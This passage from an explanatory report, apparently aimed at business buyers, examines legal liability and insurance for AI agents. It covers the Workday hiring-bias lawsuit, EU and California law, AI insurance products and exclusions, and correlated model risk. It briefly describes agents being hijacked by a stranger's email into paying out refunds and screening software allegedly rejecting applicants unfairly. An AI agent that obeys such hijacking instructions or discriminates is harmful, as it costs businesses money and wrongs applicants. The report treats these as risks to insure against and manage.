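The best-known American case concerns hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through the screening platform of Workday, a large software company, and employers rejected him every time, often within minutes. Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that he sued Workday instead of the employers in February 2023. He argued that Workday was the employers' "agent", which in law means someone who acts on another's behalf. Federal employment discrimination laws apply to agents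 as well as employers.

Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) reports that in July 2024 the court rejected a claim that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the claim that it was the employers' agent to proceed. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains that the court relied on Mobley's allegations that employers had handed over a task they would normally do themselves, and that the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The court contrasted this with software that applies an employer's criteria in a "rote way". If other courts follow this reasoning, a vendor takes on more legal risk as its product exercises more judgment, and most agent vendors advertise that their products exercise judgment.

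In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age discrimination claim against Workday to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. In June 2026 she ruled that the company must also face claims under California law, even from people who live elsewhere and applied for jobs outside the state, because it allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) adds that she allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people by using signs such as gaps in their work history. Workday denies the allegations and says that its tools don't make hiring decisions, and no court has yet found that it discriminated.

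A five-person vendor with a hiring agent should take the case seriously, because the people its agent rejects never signed its contract, so a liability cap in that contract doesn't limit what they can claim. The refund vendor has less to fear, because the argument depends on the wording of employment laws, which don't cover a shopper who is refused a refund.

California has also barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, under a state law called AB 316 that took effect in January 2026. The law doesn't make anyone liable by itself. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case, and a vendor can still argue that something else caused the harm. Members of Congress put forward bills on advanced AI in late 2026, some of which would affect developers' liability, but none is law.

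### Could liability do more harm than good?

Strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof of fault, might drive small vendors out of the market, even careful ones. A large company can pay a claim out of one week's revenue, but the legal fees from a single lawsuit might bankrupt a five-person vendor, even if it would have won.

But bankruptcy also limits what small vendors pay. In the invoice example, the vendor imposes an expected loss of $200,000 a year on other people and bears only $5,000 of it. A large competitor with the same agent would bear all $200,000, so strict liability can favour small firms over large ones. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, estimated that companies' efforts to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations in American industry by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Their evidence comes from businesses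 that exposed workers to dangerous substances, so it may not carry over to software. A large company could also put a risky agent into a subsidiary with almost no assets, so buyers should check which company is signing the contract.

The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over AI when somebody was at fault, including for kinds of harm that the new Product Liability Directive leaves out. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents involving agents. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament's centrist groups disagree about it. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," to dismiss worries about innovation.

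Liability might also discourage vendors from writing down what they know. Suppose an engineer at the file-tidying company notices that the agent sometimes deletes the wrong folder. If the family had to prove carelessness, an email about the fault could lose the vendor the case, so a cynical manager might tell staff to discuss faults only by phone. Under the directive the email matters less, because the vendor owes compensation whether or not it knew about the fault. But the email could still help prove that the agent was defective, so vendors would still have some reason to avoid written records.

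The directive only partly counters that temptation. If a product doesn't keep logs that the law requires, the court presumes it is defective. A vendor with no test results will also struggle to rebut a presumption against it. But a court can order a vendor to disclose only the evidence it has, and a vendor that never tested its agent has no results to disclose.

A business buyer can deal with this in the contract. The retailer could require the vendor to keep its test results and incident logs for three years and to report any fault within five days of finding it. The retailer could then agree to the $20,000 cap only for faults reported on time. If the vendor hid a fault that later let a thief take $150,000, it would owe the whole amount, so recording and reporting faults would cost it less than hiding them.

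## The ElevenLabs policy: insurance as evidence

For a yearly premium, an insurance policy can cover losses a vendor owes but cannot pay, up to a limit. On 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced such a policy for its voice agents, which handle customer support, sales and scheduling for other businesses.

The policy, which ElevenLabs called the first of its kind, was the first based on the AIUC-1 certificate, but insurers had covered AI before. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and Armilla (2025) launched an AI liability policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London the previous April.

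AIUC ran 5,835 tests for the certificate, and insurers then used the results to judge the risk. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist, lists the covered losses as false statements that cost somebody money, data leaks and unauthorized advice. Companies buy coverage for the three to five risks that worry them most. Traditional insurers, not AIUC, carry the risk.

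ElevenLabs has not published the insurers' names, the coverage limit, the exclusions or the premium. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that AIUC offers up to $50 million per insured company, but ElevenLabs may have bought much less. It is also unclear who can claim on the policy. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* describes the policy as covering agents that customers deploy. ElevenLabs tells those customers only that such risks "can now be insured against", which doesn't mean those risks are insured.

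Investors valued ElevenLabs at about $11 billion, and it had just raised $500 million. It could pay most claims itself, so the policy matters less to its customers than a similar one would to customers of a five-person vendor. The policy also doesn't show that a vendor that small could buy the same coverage.

### What an insurer's decision tells a buyer

An insurer's willingness to cover the refund agent gives the furniture retailer some evidence about the agent's risk, because the insurer loses money if it misjudges that risk. Liability policies also commonly require the insurer to pay even if the vendor goes bankrupt.

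Many policies, however, cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If the vendor closes in March and its policy lapses, a retailer that discovers a theft in June may get nothing. Liability insurance also pays only what the vendor legally owes. If the sales contract caps the vendor's liability at $20,000, a $1 million policy still pays the retailer no more than $20,000. The retailer should therefore negotiate a higher cap for losses the policy covers.

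Insurance can also give a judgment-proof vendor a reason to take care. In the earlier example of an agent that pays invoices, a $60,000 safeguard cut the expected loss from $200,000 a year to $40,000, but a vendor with $500,000 in assets had no financial reason to buy it. An insurer covering the whole loss would have to charge a vendor without the safeguard at least $160,000 a year more, so an insured vendor would install it. But an uninsured vendor's own expected loss is only $5,000 a year, so it won't pay $40,000 or more for a policy unless its customers or the law require one.

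### What a premium implies

Suppose an insurer charges the refund vendor $5,000 a year for up to $1 million of coverage, and expects to spend 60% of its premiums on claims. It then expects to pay an average of $3,000 a year in claims for this vendor. That could mean a 0.3% chance each year of a $1 million loss, or a 3% chance of a $100,000 loss.

The retailer usually won't know how much of the premium goes on staff, sales and profit. The same premium implies an expected loss of $2,000 if the insurer expects to spend 40% of it on claims, or $4,000 if it expects to spend 80%.

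Scarce data makes the estimate much less certain. If the insurer has covered 200 similar agents for a year without a large claim, the 3/*n* rule still allows a yearly risk of 1.5%, five times the 0.3% above. The size of a claim is also hard to predict. A false answer from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while a solar company sued Google for at least $110 million over false statements in AI search summaries (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). An insurer may charge extra for this uncertainty, or underprice the policy to gain customers and data. According to TBPN Digest, Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it learns.

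A low premium may also reflect narrow coverage. A policy that excludes hijacking might cost half as much, though the agent is no safer. The retailer learns more by comparing one insurer's quotes for identical coverage of two vendors of similar size. If one quote is $5,000 and the other $15,000, the insurer probably considers the second agent much riskier.

### Insurers are also excluding AI

A few insurers are designing policies for AI, but many others are preparing to exclude it from ordinary business insurance. Most older policies don't mention AI, and insurers call any coverage that results "silent". AIUC's July 2026 report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warns that insurers have mostly not priced this exposure. Rosanes reports AIUC's estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may come from silent coverage, and notes that AIUC would profit from demand for specialist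 coverage.

The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for US insurers, issued exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to use them, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The main form, CG 40 47, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A narrower form, from the office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. A third form applies to injuries and damage from a company's products.

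The definition of generative AI covers nearly any agent built on a language model. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that CG 40 47 may apply even if AI was only one cause of the loss.

These exclusions would barely affect the refund vendor's coverage for its main risks, because general liability policies mostly cover physical harm and defamation, not money lost through bad refunds. The vendor needs technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O), which pays when a technology company's mistake costs a customer money. According to CSIS, insurers are also seeking AI exclusions for E&O policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed excluding claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would leave an agent vendor with almost no useful coverage.

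More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Approval doesn't mean an insurer will use an exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. But the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that insurers could add exclusions with little notice when a policy renews. Some insurers instead set a lower limit for AI losses than for other claims. In July, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

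CSIS attributes much of this retreat to the problem Akerlof described, with the insurer in the position of the uninformed buyer. An insurer that charges every vendor the same average price may be left with the riskier ones.

CSIS also argues that, for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. Sales of agents so far don't support a claim that strong. ElevenLabs' platform already powered more than three million voice agents when the company announced its policy, so businesses evidently buy agents without special insurance, though they may have to bear any losses themselves.

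### What a small vendor can buy

RiskCube, an insurance broker for startups, says combined tech E&O and cyber insurance costs most early-stage AI companies $2,500 to $8,000 a year. For a vendor with five customers, that is $500 to $1,600 per customer, too little to deter a careless vendor from buying a policy. A policy therefore helps identify careful vendors only if insurers refuse careless ones or charge them far more.

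RiskCube's figures are for ordinary policies, which may exclude what an agent does. Klaimee, a startup, sells insurance for agents and accepts other startups as customers. It scans public information about the agent, asks the applicant 30 questions about how it manages the agent, and sends the agent more than 100 test inputs, some of which try to hijack it. An agent that passes 100 tests could still fail on as many as 3% of similar inputs. Klaimee promises a decision within 24 hours and lists unauthorized actions that cause financial damage among the failures it covers. FinTech Global's *Klaimee lands $5.5m to insure autonomous AI agents* (2026) also describes Klaimee's combination of an audit and insurance.

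Harbor, which launched in October 2026, insures companies that use agents. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), its software checks each of an agent's decisions against the customer's rules, blocks those that break them, and reassesses the agent whenever its model, tools or data change. An insurer with this access would notice if the refund vendor moved to a cheaper model, whereas one that relied on a yearly questionnaire might not. But Harbor works with banks, insurers and other regulated companies, so a furniture retailer may not qualify. Neither Klaimee nor Harbor has published its prices. According to Y Combinator, another startup, Mount, attacks the systems of companies that use agents to find weaknesses, then sells those companies liability insurance.

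HSB, part of Munich Re, introduced AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized companies in March 2026. Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses* reports that companies cannot buy it directly. Other insurers will add it to their business policies once regulators approve it. The losses HSB lists are bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. The policy might therefore help if a wardrobe fell on a customer after an agent wrongly said it needed no wall bracket, but probably not if the agent paid refunds to a thief.

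Munich Re's aiSure is closer to what the retailer needs. The insurer and the customer agree on a target for accuracy or errors, and the policy pays if the AI performs worse. Such a policy could back the refund vendor's promise to keep wrong refunds below 0.3%. But the published example is a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated, and a five-person vendor may not be able to afford such an evaluation.

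### The case for compulsory insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that governments should make AI developers buy liability insurance. It responds to proposals for licensed private organizations that would certify developers against safety goals set by government. A bill in the US House of Representatives would require the largest developers to hire such organizations, and Connecticut has created a pilot program that may approve up to five of them.

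Under most of these proposals, a developer would choose and pay its own certifier, which creates the same conflict of interest that SOC 2 auditors have. A developer might choose its insurer too, but an insurer that approves a dangerous developer has to pay the resulting claims. This incentive to screen developers stops at the policy limit, however, so an insurer that covers $50 million of a possible $10 billion loss has no financial reason to care about the rest.

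The proposal concerns frontier developers, the few companies that build the most advanced models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance makes such companies more careful. Trout favours requiring insurance only for the catastrophic risks of a few major developers, ideally through a specialist insurer that they own together. He expects insurance to help much less with small risks and product accidents, because companies already lose customers when their products fail. Trout works for AIUC, which insures many such failures, so this conclusion runs against his employer's interests. But companies lose customers over faults only if the customers notice them, and the furniture retailer may not notice them.

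LawAI's argument about incentives applies to small vendors too, since an assessor who loses money when it is wrong deserves more trust than one who doesn't. Insurers can also fund safety work that no single company would pay for. LawAI gives the example of fireproofing a house, which also protects the neighbours. An insurer that covers the whole street counts that benefit, which the homeowner ignores. Similarly, an insurer that covers 1,000 agent vendors might pay for a shared set of hijacking tests that no five-person company would build alone.

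A law requiring every small vendor to carry insurance would be harder to justify. Insurers might respond with cheap policies that cover little, and careless vendors would buy them too. The retailer can instead require insurance in its own contract and choose terms that match its risks.

### When insurance does not make agents safer

An insurer can profit without knowing which customers are careful. If 1,000 vendors each pay $5,000 in premiums, it collects $5 million and profits if claims and expenses stay below that. Testing each vendor's agent for $10,000 would cost twice what the insurer collects, so it has good reason to rely on a questionnaire.

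Research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, cited by CSIS, found that cyber insurers similarly competed on price and breadth of coverage instead of demanding better security. They set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. The researchers also argue that insurers may have financed ransomware gangs by reimbursing ransom payments. Automated tests like Klaimee's could make inspection cheap enough for small policies, but an insurer that competes for customers may still hesitate to refuse one.

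Insurance can also make a vendor less careful, because the insurer pays for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout lists the usual remedies, which include charging riskier policyholders more, monitoring them, and making them pay a deductible. Insurers may also refuse claims from a policyholder that broke the policy's conditions. That gives the vendor a reason to keep its promises, but it can hurt the retailer. If the vendor tells its insurer that it runs weekly tests but later stops running them, the insurer might refuse to pay for a theft that the retailer could not have prevented.

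### One model beneath many agents

Insurers can usually cover many customers because few of them have a loss at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss in a year, and charges a $2,000 premium for each. It collects $2 million and expects to pay $1 million in claims. If the losses are independent, the chance that claims exceed the premiums is less than 0.2%.

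Now suppose that all the agents run on the same model, and the 1% is the chance that a fault in the model makes them all fail at once. The expected loss is still $1 million a year, but in a year when the fault occurs, the insurer owes $100 million, 50 times what it collected. It might then be unable to pay the retailer's claim, even if the claim is valid.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider this dependence on a few models the only genuinely new obstacle to insuring AI. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has warned that insurers could not afford a provider's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses. AIUC's report describes a scenario, not a forecast, with about $100 billion in direct losses.

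CSIS proposes that the US government prepare to cover part of any such catastrophe, as it does for nuclear accidents and terrorism. Buyers can also make one less likely. If each of the 1,000 agents could spend no more than $2,000 a day and every buyer caught the problem within a week, the total would be at most $14 million instead of $100 million.

### What to ask about a vendor's policy

Advertisements for AI insurance are a poor guide to what it covers. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public material named it, and warn that the actual contracts may cover less. The retailer should therefore ask for the policy itself, including any added exclusions, as well as the short certificate that proves the vendor has insurance. Five questions would cover most of what it needs to know:

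- Which losses does the policy name? The retailer should look for wrong refunds, hijacking, stolen keys and leaked customer data. Hijacking needs particular care, because a cyber policy may require "unauthorized access" to a computer system, and a stranger who emails a customer-service address has arguably not broken into anything.
- What are the limit and deductible for each event, and what counts as one event? Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan note that this can be hard to decide when an AI tool repeats an error. Suppose a model change causes 200 wrong refunds of $100, and the deductible is $5,000 per event. If they count as one event, the insurer pays $15,000. If they count as 200 events, it pays nothing. The retailer should also ask about the yearly limit, since one break-in at the vendor could lead all five customers to claim from the same policy.
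- What does the policy exclude? Chubb, an insurer, suggests asking whether an exclusion applies when AI is only part of the cause. The definition of "user" matters too. If it includes only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover what an agent does by itself.
- Who is insured? If only the vendor is, the retailer normally has to show that the vendor owes it money, and any cap in their contract still applies. The policy should name the company that signed the contract, not a parent company or the platform on which the vendor built its agent.
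- What could end the coverage? The retailer needs the expiry date, the deadline for claims, and any conditions that the vendor must meet, such as running weekly tests or reporting a change of model.

The vendor can also ask its broker to write to the insurer and ask whether the policy would cover this case: a stranger's email makes the agent send out $14,000 over a week, and the retailer demands the money back. The insurer may not commit itself in advance, but if it points to an exclusion, the retailer learns about it before losing any money.
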